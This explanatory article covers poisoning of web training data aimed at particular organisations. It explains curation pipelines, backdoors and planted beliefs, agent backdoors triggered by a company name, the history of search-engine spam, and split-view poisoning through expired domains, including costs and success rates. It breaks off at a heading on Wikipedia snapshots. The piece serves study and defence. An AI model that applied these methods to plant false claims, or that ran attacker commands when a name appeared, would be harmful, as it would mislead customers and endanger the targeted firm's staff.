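# Poisoning web training data to target particular organisations

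## How web text becomes a model, and what it means to target an organisation

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from text, most of which comes from the open web, where nearly anyone can publish. This makes them vulnerable to data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. In entity-targeted poisoning, the effect appears when a particular company, product or person comes up. The model might repeat a false story about a firm, steer customers towards a rival, or run something harmful on an employee's computer. The security organisation OWASP, which keeps a widely used list of software risks, covers the problem in an entry called *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*. One scenario in the entry is a competitor who writes false documents so that a model will learn from them.

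How much a company should worry depends on what happens to a web page between publication and the finished model. Much web text never reaches the training data.

### From page to model

A language model handles text as tokens, short chunks that may be a whole word, part of one or a punctuation mark. In English, a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Developers measure a model's training text, or corpus, in tokens, and a modern corpus contains trillions of them.

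Most of those tokens come from web crawls. A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Many developers use the copies that Common Crawl, a non-profit, gives away. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reported 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, gathered between 7 and 20 August. About a third of the addresses were new to the archive.

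Commercial developers seldom publish how they process a crawl. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, does, so its Olmo 3 models are a good example. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 104 Common Crawl archives holding 252.6 billion documents, none newer than 31 December 2024. Their curation pipeline (the programs that turn a crawl into a corpus) extracted the plain text and removed spam, repetitive pages, pages of the wrong length and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates reduced this to 9.7 billion. The team then scored the remaining pages for quality, dropped the worst and repeated the best. The final mix held 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. Common Crawl supplied 76.1% of the tokens, and the rest came from scientific papers, computer code and a few smaller sources.

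That is about 4.4 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would finish in roughly 34,000 years. Sampling hardly helps. If an attacker had planted 300 of those documents, a random sample of 100,000 would have less than a 1% chance of containing any of them. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) call such datasets "beyond what humans can scrutinize". Developers instead rely on automatic filters, which were not designed to catch attackers. Graf and colleagues point out that these filters judge the quality of whole documents.

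Pretraining comes next. For Olmo 3, pretraining and two shorter follow-on stages took about 47 of the 56 days from the start of training to the finished model. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and programming languages this way. The procedure doesn't check whether sentences are true, so if enough pages state that a firm went bankrupt, "bankrupt" becomes a likely word after the firm's name, even if it didn't.

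A pretrained model only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that can run commands and edit files. Developers train it on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and then reward it for good results (reinforcement learning). Zhang, Rando and colleagues observe in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) that companies often check post-training data by hand and curate it heavily. This makes web text easier to poison, but anything an attacker plants there has to survive clean post-training before it reaches customers.

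### Backdoors and planted beliefs

Researchers use the word "poisoning" for several things. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) separates data poisoning, where the attacker alters only the training data, from model poisoning, where the attacker also tampers with the training procedure and gives the victim the finished model. OWASP's definition also covers embeddings, the numerical form in which some search tools store documents. A stranger posting on the web can carry out only data poisoning, and must do so without knowing the model's design, the rest of the corpus or the post-training method.

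A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular text, the trigger, appears in the model's input. In a common laboratory version, the model answers normally until its input contains an odd string of characters, then produces gibberish. A tester who does not know the trigger has no reason to type it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) explain in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor because the bad behaviour appears only under very specific conditions.

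Belief manipulation needs no trigger, so it shifts a model's answers about a subject for every user who asks. Zhang and colleagues trained models with three kinds of backdoor and one kind of belief manipulation. Their example of belief manipulation is a chatbot that always rates one brand of printer above another. "Belief" is a figure of speech here, as they counted the manipulation as successful when the model assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted brand than to one favouring its competitor.

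These techniques can affect an organisation in three ways. The first is to change what the model says about the organisation, for example that it faces a lawsuit or that its product contains something toxic. The second is to change what the model recommends when a user is choosing between rivals. Graf and colleagues tested this with pairs of real competitors, including Boeing and Airbus, and measured how far planted text shifted a model towards one of the two. These first two effects are usually belief manipulation, and they mislead customers, journalists and investors.

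Poisoning can also change what a model does when the organisation's name turns up in its work, which is a separate and worse problem. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small command-line agents on a corpus containing a small amount of poisoned data. The agents behaved normally on ordinary tasks, but when a task involved a file path containing a certain company's name, they could run a command chosen by the attacker. The company's own staff are the most likely people to have such paths on their machines, so an attack could target the company without involving its customers or affecting its reputation.

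### Why a name differs from a secret trigger

When the trigger is a secret string, somebody still has to get it into the model's input after training, either by typing it or by leaving it on a page that an agent will read. A company's name needs no such step because it already appears in users' ordinary requests. Hu and colleagues distinguish rare-string triggers, which never occur in normal text, from ordinary-string triggers, which the victim's own request supplies. Fendley and colleagues call the second kind an identity trigger, meaning that the model misbehaves on input the attacker has not changed.

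Users often name organisations in their questions to chatbots. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a test in which the firm Podqi asked three chatbots plain shopping questions about some 151 brands, such as where to buy the brand and whether it ships abroad. Between 4% and 15% of the answers, depending on the chatbot, showed a risky site, and smaller brands seemed to fare worst. The test did not look for planted training data, but it shows that an ordinary question that names a brand can be enough to bring out a chatbot's errors about that brand.

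The other difference works against the attacker. Unlike a secret string, which means nothing to a model before the poisoning, a company's name already appears in news stories, reviews, product manuals, complaints and job adverts. Planted text has to compete with all of these, so it is probably harder to change what a model says about a household name than about a firm with only a dozen pages written about it. But the planted text probably competes only with text about the same claim. A famous company may have millions of pages about its products and none about an invented incident at a subsidiary, so a false story about that incident would have little to compete with.

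Behaviour triggered by a company's name is also easy to discover. No one can test a model on every possible string, but a company can test it on its own name, and auditors and reporters will see any effect that every user sees. If the behaviour also depends on a narrower circumstance, such as a particular kind of task, it is harder to find by asking simple questions, but it also appears less often.

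### One false story by two routes

Marrowby Cycles is an invented company that sells cargo bikes from a single workshop. A rival falsely claims on several public sites that the bikes' brakes fail on hills. The claim can reach a chatbot's users through retrieval or training, and people often confuse the two.

Retrieval means looking up web pages at the time of answering. When a shopper asks whether Marrowby's bikes are safe, the chatbot's software turns the question into a search, ranks the pages it finds and passes the best few to the model, which writes an answer with citations. The model's weights don't change. New material can appear in answers quickly. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, which explicitly excludes training data, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) posted material about a concept they had made up, and eight of ten AI-search services cited it within seven days. The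 delay ranged from 24 hours to more than five days. In a separate test, one service cited a planted page within an hour.

A made-up concept has no rival pages, so those figures somewhat overstate an attacker's chances. The same applies to the best-known stunt of this kind, from February 2026. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC's Thomas Germain describes publishing a page that made false claims about Germain's skill at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, according to the passage that CleanTechnica (2026) quotes, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Claude was not. Germain has a real public record, but presumably no other page in it dealt with hot dogs. Marrowby's vulnerability would depend on whether anyone had written honestly about its brakes.

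The retrieval effect lasts as long as the story stays online and ranks well. Germain found that editing the page seemed to change the chatbots' answers. If the sites delete the story about Marrowby, or the search service stops using those sites, the answers should recover once the index is updated, without any change to the model.

The same story takes far longer to reach users through training. A crawler has to save the page, and a developer then has to include it in a corpus and train a model on it. The newest web text in Olmo 3 dated from the end of 2024, and the paper describing the finished models came out in December 2025, so even a story that just made the cut-off would have taken most of a year to have any effect. If the story did get into the model's weights, users would encounter it even with web search switched off, in every product built on that model, for as long as the model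 stayed in use.

Deleting the page would not change that model. It might not protect the next one either, because old crawls stay in the archive and developers reuse them. Olmo 3, for example, drew on 104 archives. Graf and colleagues warn that undoing the effects of poisoned pretraining data may require retraining from scratch. For the largest Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, one full run took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs and cost $2.75 million. No developer is going to spend that much for one bicycle workshop. More training on clean text is cheaper, and Souly and colleagues found that it weakened a backdoor, though slowly and unevenly. For Marrowby's owner, the developer might correct the answer in the next release or filter it.

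Asking the question again with search turned off gives a rough idea of whether the claim came from training or from search. If the chatbot repeats the claim, training is the more likely source, although chatbots also invent things that no page ever contained.

### What an attack through training needs

For poison to travel the training route, six things have to happen.

1. Someone places the text on a page. Forums, wikis and comment sections accept text from strangers. An attacker can also change what a web address serves after a dataset has listed it and before users download it (split-view poisoning), or edit a page shortly before a scheduled snapshot, which then keeps the edit even if someone soon reverts it (frontrunning poisoning).
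2. A crawler collects it. No crawl covers the whole web, and many sites block crawlers.
3. The curation pipeline keeps it. Fewer than 4% of the documents that Ettinger and colleagues started with survived filtering and deduplication. An original page in English had better odds than that, since foreign-language pages and copies account for part of the loss.
4. The model learns from it. For a simple backdoor, Souly and colleagues found 250 documents sufficient in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Other effects may need more.
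5. The effect outlasts post-training. Here the results are mixed. Three of the four attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried left a measurable trace, and the fourth, meant to switch off a model's safety training, did not. The agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues survived.
6. The effect shows in use. The name has to come up in a setting close enough to what the model learned, and nothing else may get in the way, such as a retrieved page that contradicts the planted claim or a prompt asking the user to approve a command.

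Graf and colleagues write the first three conditions as a product of probabilities for a single document:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

Each factor assumes that the document has passed the steps before it, so one very low factor makes the whole product low. The multiplication covers only the first three of the six conditions, because the last three concern the model as a whole and not any one document. An attacker can offset poor odds per document by posting more documents, but volume may do much less against post-training. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, raising the poison rate (the share of training tokens that come from planted text) a hundredfold left the bias between companies almost the same after fine-tuning, at 2.6 percentage points above a clean model, against 2.3.

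## What search engines learned from spam

People were publishing web pages to mislead search engines long before anyone trained a chatbot. A search engine crawls the web, indexes the words it finds and ranks the pages that match a query, and a high rank brings visitors and money. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the 1998 paper that introduced Google, already noted that numerous companies specialised in manipulating search engines for profit. The decades since then show how attackers and defenders act when strangers can write part of a machine's input, though not all of this applies to training.

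### How spammers fool a ranking

Early search engines relied mostly on the words on a page, so spammers used keyword stuffing, which means filling a page with search terms, often where no human will see them. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, give the example of a pornography site that adds thousands of invisible keywords on other subjects, so that people searching for those subjects end up there.

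A website that uses cloaking recognises a search engine's crawler and sends it a different page from the one human visitors get. Google's spam policies give the example of a site that shows the crawler a page about travel destinations and shows people a page about discount drugs. In February 2006 Google removed BMW's German site from its results for a similar trick. The crawler was receiving pages stuffed with the German for "used car", while browsers redirected human visitors to an ordinary page. BMW took the pages down and was back in the results within days.

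Once search engines began to count links, spammers made links as well. A link farm is a group of pages that exist only to link to a page the spammer wants to promote. Comment spam places the links on other people's sites, through blog comments and forum posts. Some spammers buy a domain name that its owner has let lapse, because links from the old days still point to it. Google's examples include casino pages on what used to be an elementary school's site. (Lapsed domains are also a weakness of published training datasets, for a different reason.)

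Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the trade of raising a site's rank in search results. Most spam promotes whoever pays for it, but negative SEO uses spam to lower a competitor's rank. One method is to point thousands of obviously spammy links at the competitor's site in the hope that the search engine will penalise it. Well-documented cases are scarce, partly because the victim can't see who paid for a link.

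### PageRank, link farms and TrustRank

Google's original answer to keyword stuffing was PageRank, which scores a page by the links that other pages give it. A link from a high-scoring page is worth more, and a page with many outgoing links passes less through each. In the form that Gyöngyi and colleagues use, the score r of a page p is:

r(p) = α × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α) × 1/N

The sum runs over every page q that links to p. ω(q) is the number of links on page q, N is the number of pages on the web, and α is usually 0.85. Brin and Page explain the score through an imaginary surfer who clicks links at random and occasionally gets bored and jumps to a random page. A page's score is the chance of finding the surfer there. The second half of the formula covers the jumps and gives every page a small minimum score.

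Suppose the whole web consists of three pages: a cycling magazine, the invented workshop Marrowby Cycles, and Marrowby's rival. The magazine and Marrowby link to each other. The rival links to the magazine, but no page links to the rival, so it scores only the minimum, 0.15/3 = 0.05. The magazine scores 0.486 and Marrowby 0.464.

The rival creates five empty pages that link to its site, and replaces its link to the magazine with links to those five. Its score rises to 0.355, nearly three times Marrowby's, although nobody else has changed a link. Each empty page starts with the minimum score and passes 85% of its score to the rival, which passes 85% back, so the rival ends up with about 19 times the minimum. The multiple would be the same on a web of billions of pages, but a popular site there would have far more than 19 times the minimum, so five pages would not beat it.

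TrustRank, the remedy Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed, changes the second half of the formula. A human expert checks a small set of "seed" pages, and the bored surfer may jump only to the good ones. All other pages start with no trust and can gain it only through links. This works because good pages seldom link to bad ones. Brin and Page had noted six years earlier that restricting the jumps to one page or a few could make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system".

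If the magazine is the only seed, the rival and its five pages score zero, no matter how many more pages the rival adds. But if the rival posts a comment on the magazine's site with a link to its own, it receives half of the trust that the magazine passes on, and the five empty pages keep that trust circulating.

| Page | PageRank before the spam | PageRank with five spam pages | TrustRank with five spam pages | TrustRank after one comment link |
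|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine | 0.486 | 0.125 | 0.541 | 0.235 |
| Marrowby | 0.464 | 0.125 | 0.459 | 0.100 |
| Rival | 0.050 | 0.355 | 0 | 0.360 |
| Five spam pages together | none | 0.395 | 0 | 0.306 |

A web this small exaggerates the effect, but Gyöngyi and colleagues found the same problem in their seven-page example. A bad page with a single link from a good one scored 0.13, close to the good pages, while an honest page without incoming links scored zero. They note that such links can come from unmoderated message boards or from honest people linking to a "honey pot", a spam site that offers something useful to attract links.

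TrustRank did fairly well on the real web. The team used the August 2003 index of AltaVista, then a major search engine, which covered about 31 million sites. They inspected 1,250 candidate seeds and kept 178, all with a clearly identifiable organisation behind them. To test the scores, they sorted the sites into 20 groups from highest-scoring to lowest and judged a sample from each. Almost 20% of the usable sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, while the top five TrustRank groups contained virtually none. One author did all the judging because outside experts had no time, so some bias is possible.

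TrustRank gave a score of zero to every site that nobody linked to, more than a third of the total, so its scores did not separate the honest ones from the spam. A developer who trained a language model only on vetted sites and their neighbours would similarly keep out a good deal of planted text, but also much of what honest people had written about small firms like Marrowby.

### "Miserable failure"

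The best-known attack on a named person exploited the wording of links. Brin and Page had designed Google to treat the words in a link as a description of the page it points to, because those words often describe the page better than its own text does. Strangers could therefore make a page rank for words that did not appear on it. In a prank called a Google bomb, a group of people do this by linking to somebody else's page with the same phrase.

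In the autumn of 2003 a blogger, George Johnston, asked readers to link to President George W. Bush's official biography with the words "miserable failure". By December the biography was Google's top result for the phrase. Search Engine Land's *Google Kills Bush's Miserable Failure Search & Other Google Bombs* (2007) puts the number of links at a few hundred at most. ClickZ's *Google's (and Inktomi's) Miserable Failure* reported in January 2004 that the tactic also worked on the search engine Inktomi, but not on Teoma, a search engine that analysed links differently.

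Google did nothing at first. Its technology director, Craig Silverstein, told The New York Times that no user was hurt, because the prank was not displacing any legitimate page for the phrase. Search Engine Land disagreed. The phrase came from the campaign of Dick Gephardt, who was running for president against Bush, and Gephardt's site had fallen from third place to eighth in two weeks as more pranksters joined in. By September 2005 the word "failure" also led to Bush, and some users took this for Google's political opinion. Mayer (2005) explained the result on Google's blog in *Googlebombing 'failure'*. Google said it did not condone the practice but was reluctant to change results by hand.

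The fix came on 25 January 2007, more than three years after the bomb first worked. In *A quick word about Googlebombs*, Moulton and Carattini (2007) announced an algorithm that replaced most bombed results with articles about the prank. They counted fewer than a hundred well-known bombs and said that bombs very rarely affected common queries. An obscure phrase is vulnerable because few pages are relevant to it, and the same is true of an invented incident at a famous company.

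The Google bomb then returned. In 2006 the White House had redirected Bush's biography to a general page about presidents, probably to escape the links, and the old links now counted towards that page. In January 2009 the Los Angeles Times' *Bush administration hands off ‘failure’ Google bombs to Obama* reported that a Google search for "failure" led to Barack Obama. Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against web spam, explained why in *Detecting Googlebombs*.

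Google used one program to detect bombs and another to suppress them. The suppression program ran all the time, but the detection program had to process the whole index, and Google had run it only five or six times in 2008. An earlier run had missed the bomb for "failure". After the press coverage, Google ran the detection program again and it found the bomb.

### J.C. Penney's links

Thousands of pages compete for the search term "dresses", compared with few honest ones for "miserable failure". Over the 2010 holiday season, the American retailer J.C. Penney ranked first on Google for "dresses", "bedding", "area rugs" and many other terms. David Segal of The New York Times asked a search specialist, Doug Pierce, to find out why. Pierce found 2,015 pages that linked to Penney's site with phrases such as "casual dresses". Many of the pages had nothing to do with clothes, and some sat on nearly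 abandoned sites.

Segal took the findings to Google, which manually demoted Penney on the evening of 9 February 2011, three days before the article appeared. Between seven and nine o'clock, Penney fell from first to 71st in the results for "Samsonite carry on luggage". Penney denied authorising the links and dismissed its search consultancy.

Competition from honest pages had made the manipulation more expensive but had not prevented it. Google's systems did not catch it in time either, although Google had found violations involving Penney's site three times before, most recently in November 2010. A journalist uncovered it with the help of a hired expert. Once Google knew, it undid months of manipulation in one evening.

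### Countermeasures from 2005 to 2026

In January 2005, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft agreed on a defence against comment spam. Websites could add a "nofollow" tag to links that visitors posted, and the search engines would give those links no credit. In the toy example, a nofollow tag on the magazine's comment section returns the rival's TrustRank to zero. Spammers kept posting anyway, because posting took almost no effort and many sites did not use the tag. Google's policies still call for nofollow or a similar tag on paid links. The tag does little against data poisoning, because it leaves the comment's text on the page, where a crawler can collect it.

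Google's Penguin update, released on 24 April 2012, targeted sites with spammy links and stuffed keywords. Google estimated that it would noticeably affect about 3% of searches in English. Site owners who had never bought links also had reason to worry, because a rival could buy links to their sites. A reader of Cutts's post had asked in 2009 what happens when a competitor bombs a site with links to get it penalised.

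In October 2012 Google introduced the disavow tool, which lets site owners list links they want Google to ignore. This gave victims of negative SEO a remedy, but they had to find the bad links themselves and then wait for Google to refresh Penguin, which it did only occasionally. After the October 2014 update, the next did not come until September 2016. From then on Penguin ran continuously and mostly ignored spammy links instead of demoting the site they pointed to, so saboteurs had much less to gain.

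Language model developers could repeat the earlier mistake. If a curation pipeline responded to a cluster of suspicious pages about a company by dropping every page that mentioned it, an attacker could remove the company from the corpus by posting obvious spam about it. Discarding only the suspicious pages would avoid this.

Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced three policies. One bans buying expired domains mainly to manipulate search rankings. Another bans producing pages in bulk for that purpose, whether people or programs write them. Google had previously aimed this rule at automatically generated text, but it was no longer always clear whether a program alone had written a page. The third policy covers pages that outsiders place on a respected site to benefit from its reputation.

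Southern (2026) reported in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that by June 2026 the spam policies also covered attempts to manipulate the AI answers in Google's search results. Google also updated its spam detection more often, with four updates between March and September. In *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, Montti (2026) collected reports that the August update focused on mass-produced AI text.

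The search consultant Lily Ray expects a larger crackdown. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that Ray sees a cycle in the industry in which someone finds a tactic, it spreads, and the search engine eventually builds a system to stop it. Rijo points out that Ray sells help to sites that Google has penalised, so she has a commercial interest in the forecast, though the cycle fits the history well enough.

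Enforcement also has legal limits. On 30 August 2026 Google stopped applying manual demotions under its policy on borrowed reputation for users in the European Economic Area, though it can still demote the same pages for users elsewhere. *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the change to Google's attempt to settle a case under the EU's Digital Markets Act.

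### Where the comparison with poisoning breaks down

The search marketer Reza Moaiandin argues in Search Engine Journal's *AI Poisoning* (2025) that the old spam tricks have returned and that AI companies are as unprepared as Google was in its early days. Poisoning does resemble search spam in how an attacker places text on the web. After that, training differs from search in some ways that help attackers and others that help defenders.

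Slow feedback is the defender's biggest advantage. A spammer could change a page, watch its rank over the following days and keep whatever worked. Someone trying to poison a model posts text and then waits months for a release. If nothing happens, the cause could be the crawler, a filter, competing text or post-training, and commercial developers don't publish enough for an outsider to tell which. Even an apparent success could be one of the model's ordinary errors. Moaiandin acknowledges that people who post false content have no control over how developers filter and weight it. The advantage is smaller where developers publish their corpora, as the Olmo 3 team does, because anyone can check what got in.

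Delay also makes poisoning hard to sell as a service. The links to J.C. Penney's site brought results within a single holiday season, but a consultancy selling poisoned training data could not promise a client results by a given date, or prove afterwards that it had caused them.

Manipulation is harder to undo in a trained model than in a search engine, which favours the attacker. Google could demote Penney in two hours because a search engine recalculates its rankings from stored pages and can discount a bad link when it does. A trained model keeps what it learned from a page even after the page is gone. But quick correction in search also depended on Google's willingness to act, and it left "miserable failure" in place for three years.

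The attacker is also harder to trace and punish. A search result shows the address of the page it leads to, which gave Pierce a place to start looking for links. A chatbot that answers from its training doesn't give an address. Penney had rankings to lose, as does any firm that spams on its own behalf, but an anonymous attacker spreading a false story about Marrowby may have no site to demote.

Spam also has to stay online to keep working, while planted training text only has to be there when a crawler visits. Moaiandin advises companies to watch forums and review sites and to get suspicious pages removed before there are 250 of them, the number in the study by Souly and colleagues. Removing pages before a crawl helps, but the study tested a simple backdoor, so 250 is not a threshold for false claims about a brand.

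Which of these differences matters most depends on who is attacking. Slow, unreliable feedback would deter most people who made a living from search spam, because they needed methods they could repeat for the next client. It would be less likely to deter someone with a grudge against one company, who can post the text once and lose little if it never works.

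## Poisoning published datasets through expired domains and timed edits

Someone who can alter a dataset that developers already use has less to do than a spammer, who has to outrank every other page that answers the same query. The dataset's makers have already chosen the material, and developers trust their choice. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this. Split-view poisoning exploits domain names that lapse after a dataset has listed them, and frontrunning poisoning exploits Wikipedia's schedule for publishing copies of its content. Government guidance on data security now names both attacks. The paper's measurements date from 2022 and 2023, and maintainers have since closed some of the gaps.

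### Datasets that are lists of addresses

Image models learn from pictures paired with captions, and the largest public collections contain billions of pairs. Hardly anyone distributes that many pictures, because storing and sending them would be expensive and the publisher would run into copyright and privacy law. In a 2023 talk, Carlini asks how to distribute a dataset with five billion images and answers, "you don't". Instead, the publisher releases an index, a table with a web address and a caption on each line. Anyone who wants the dataset runs a program that visits the addresses and saves whatever comes back.

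The captions in the index stay the same, but a picture can change after the dataset's makers looked at it, so that later users download something the makers never saw. Most such changes are harmless, as when a site shrinks its photos to load faster. But a website's owner only rents its domain name, usually by the year. When the owner stops paying, anyone can rent the name and decide what every old address on the site returns.

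Suppose a cycling club put a photo of a Marrowby cargo bike on its website, and an image dataset listed the photo's address with the caption "Marrowby cargo bike on the seafront". The club folds and its domain lapses. Marrowby's rival registers the domain and puts a picture of a bike with a snapped frame at the same address. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the broken bike with the old caption. The rival can't change the caption or affect copies downloaded earlier.

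Unlike a search spammer, who buys a lapsed domain for its old links, the rival wants its entries in the index.

### What the lapsed domains controlled

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten image datasets in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired if none of their lookups found it. They then checked which expired domains were for sale and at what price. For $60 a year or less, a buyer could control at least 0.01% of each dataset, which is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and about 75,000 in COYO-700M.

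The paper's 2024 revision updated the prices and added three datasets released after the first version. The figures for buyable data and downloads in this table are minimums.

| Dataset | Released | Entries (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads a month | Content hashes by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% | not measured | no |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% | not measured | no |
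| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% | not measured | no |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 | added |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 | added |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 | added |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 | weaker kind only |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 | added |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 33 | added |
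| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 | added |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 | no |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 | yes, seldom checked |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 | yes, seldom checked |

Older datasets have more lapsed domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. When COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, $1,000 would already have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.1% of it. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the entries, and some sites had disappeared in that time.

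Buying an expired domain can affect only people who still download its images, because the new owner can't alter the copies many developers already had. To find out how many people were still downloading, the team bought six lapsed domains for each of the ten original datasets, the three with the most images and three chosen at random. Their server logged every image request and returned a "not found" message, so nobody received altered data. Each domain's home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner, but nobody got in touch.

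The server ran for twelve months from August 2022 and received about 15 million requests a month. Some came from search crawlers and other unrelated visitors, so the team counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the pictures the team controlled in that dataset, including some from each of the six domains, and if at least half of its requests were for that dataset. Most of these visitors requested pictures in the same order as the dataset's index. That order is random, so the match is hard to explain unless they were downloading the dataset.

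By this count, the team could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in the six months of logging covered by the paper's first version. Carlini said in the talk that anyone who had downloaded one of these datasets in the last six months had "trusted me not to poison you". The billion-image datasets had fewer downloads than the small ones because people mostly use extracts, such as LAION-Aesthetics.

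### A test with 1,000 replaced images

Controlling 0.01% of a dataset only helps an attacker if that share is enough to change a model. Carlini and Andreas Terzis had already poisoned image models trained on 3 million pictures, but the attacker in that work could choose the captions, which someone who buys a domain can't do. LAION-400M is also more than a hundred times larger than that earlier dataset.

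The team therefore ran the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, without putting anything on the web. They trained a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with words and can then pick the label that best fits a photo. They tried to make the model give a particular picture the wrong label, such as "apple" for something unrelated to apples. They also tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, reject a harmless picture as unsafe for work.

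For each target picture, they chose 1,000 images by caption from those a domain buyer could have controlled, and replaced them. These made up 0.00025% of the dataset. Buying the domains would have cost at most $1,000 in total for each of the two aims. The attack succeeded for 60% of the pictures in the labelling test and about 90% in the filter test ("above 90%" in the paper's main text).

Each test used only ten pictures, so these rates mean about six and nine successes. To save money, the team trained a single model on all the changes at once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs. Each attack also targeted one picture, which is much narrower than changing what a model associates with a name. Still, the tests answered the main objection to the $60 figure, because the attack needed far less than 0.01% of the data and worked with captions that other people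 had written.

### The search for earlier attacks

Lapsed domains had been on sale for years before anyone published this attack, so someone might already have used them to poison a dataset. To check, Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed owner since a dataset's release and whose images had also changed.

They began with CC-3M because they had the original pictures. Among domains with more than ten images, one fitted the description. It belonged to a squatter, someone who buys up domain names to resell them or earn money from visitors, and it answered every image request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison, which flagged any change to a file, added two more domains. Both belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse and re-encoded their images.

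LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had saved the original pictures. The team could only compare numerical summaries of them with its own downloads from April and August 2022. By August, 183 million images no longer closely matched their summaries, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains had at least one such image. The team inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes. Some still had their original owners, some were for sale and some had taken pictures down, but the team found nothing malicious.

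This is decent evidence that nobody had attacked these two datasets on a large scale by August 2022, but weaker evidence against small attacks. A successful attack in the team's own test needed only 1,000 images, which could be hard to spot among 183 million that had changed for ordinary reasons. The search would also have missed an attacker who broke into a website without buying its domain, and it ended before the paper made the attack method public.

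### Content hashes and harmless changes

The standard defence is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. The publisher computes a hash for each picture when building the dataset and adds it to the index. The download program then hashes each picture it downloads and discards any whose hash doesn't match the index. In the Marrowby example, the program would discard the picture of the broken bike.

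Rejecting every image whose hash has changed would discard many harmless images. CC-3M had 3.3 million images in 2018. When researchers downloaded it again in 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Requiring a match would have removed the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still available.

Not all of those losses matter, because a hash check rejects ruined photos as well as ones that have only been resized. According to the first version of the paper, more than half of the pictures that still downloaded from PubFig, a collection of photos of 200 public figures, had changed. A program trained on the unchanged pictures could identify the person in only 46.8% of the changed ones, so many of these had become useless for training anyway. Some were now placeholders and others had watermarks across the face. In FaceScrub, a similar collection,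 about 30% had changed, and the program still recognised 88.2% of those.

Unlike a cryptographic hash, a perceptual hash stays the same when a picture is altered but still looks much the same. The COYO-700M dataset includes perceptual hashes. But an attacker can craft an altered picture that keeps the original's perceptual hash, so these hashes give little protection against a deliberate attack.

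Hashes also help only if someone checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub both had cryptographic hashes before the study, but neither had an official download program. The team examined the six most popular unofficial programs for each dataset and found that only one of the six verified the hashes.

Carlini and colleagues wrote to the maintainers of every dataset they had found vulnerable. The maintainers of the four LAION datasets, CC-3M and Conceptual 12M added hashes of the image contents. The team also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their server. The option protects anyone who turns it on. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional. According to the paper, many people prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one.

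Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper but objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so exposes no flaw in any established defence. The authors replied that the checks were missing from every large dataset of the past decade, and that three more had been released without them since the paper first appeared. They compared the problem to SQL injection, a well-known attack on databases that is fully preventable but still works wherever programmers neglect the remedy. The reviewers were right that the idea behind the defence was old, but anyone who downloaded one of these datasets without it was still exposed. The choice to make hashes optional also suggests that the gap wasn't only an oversight.

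### Wikipedia's predictable snapshots

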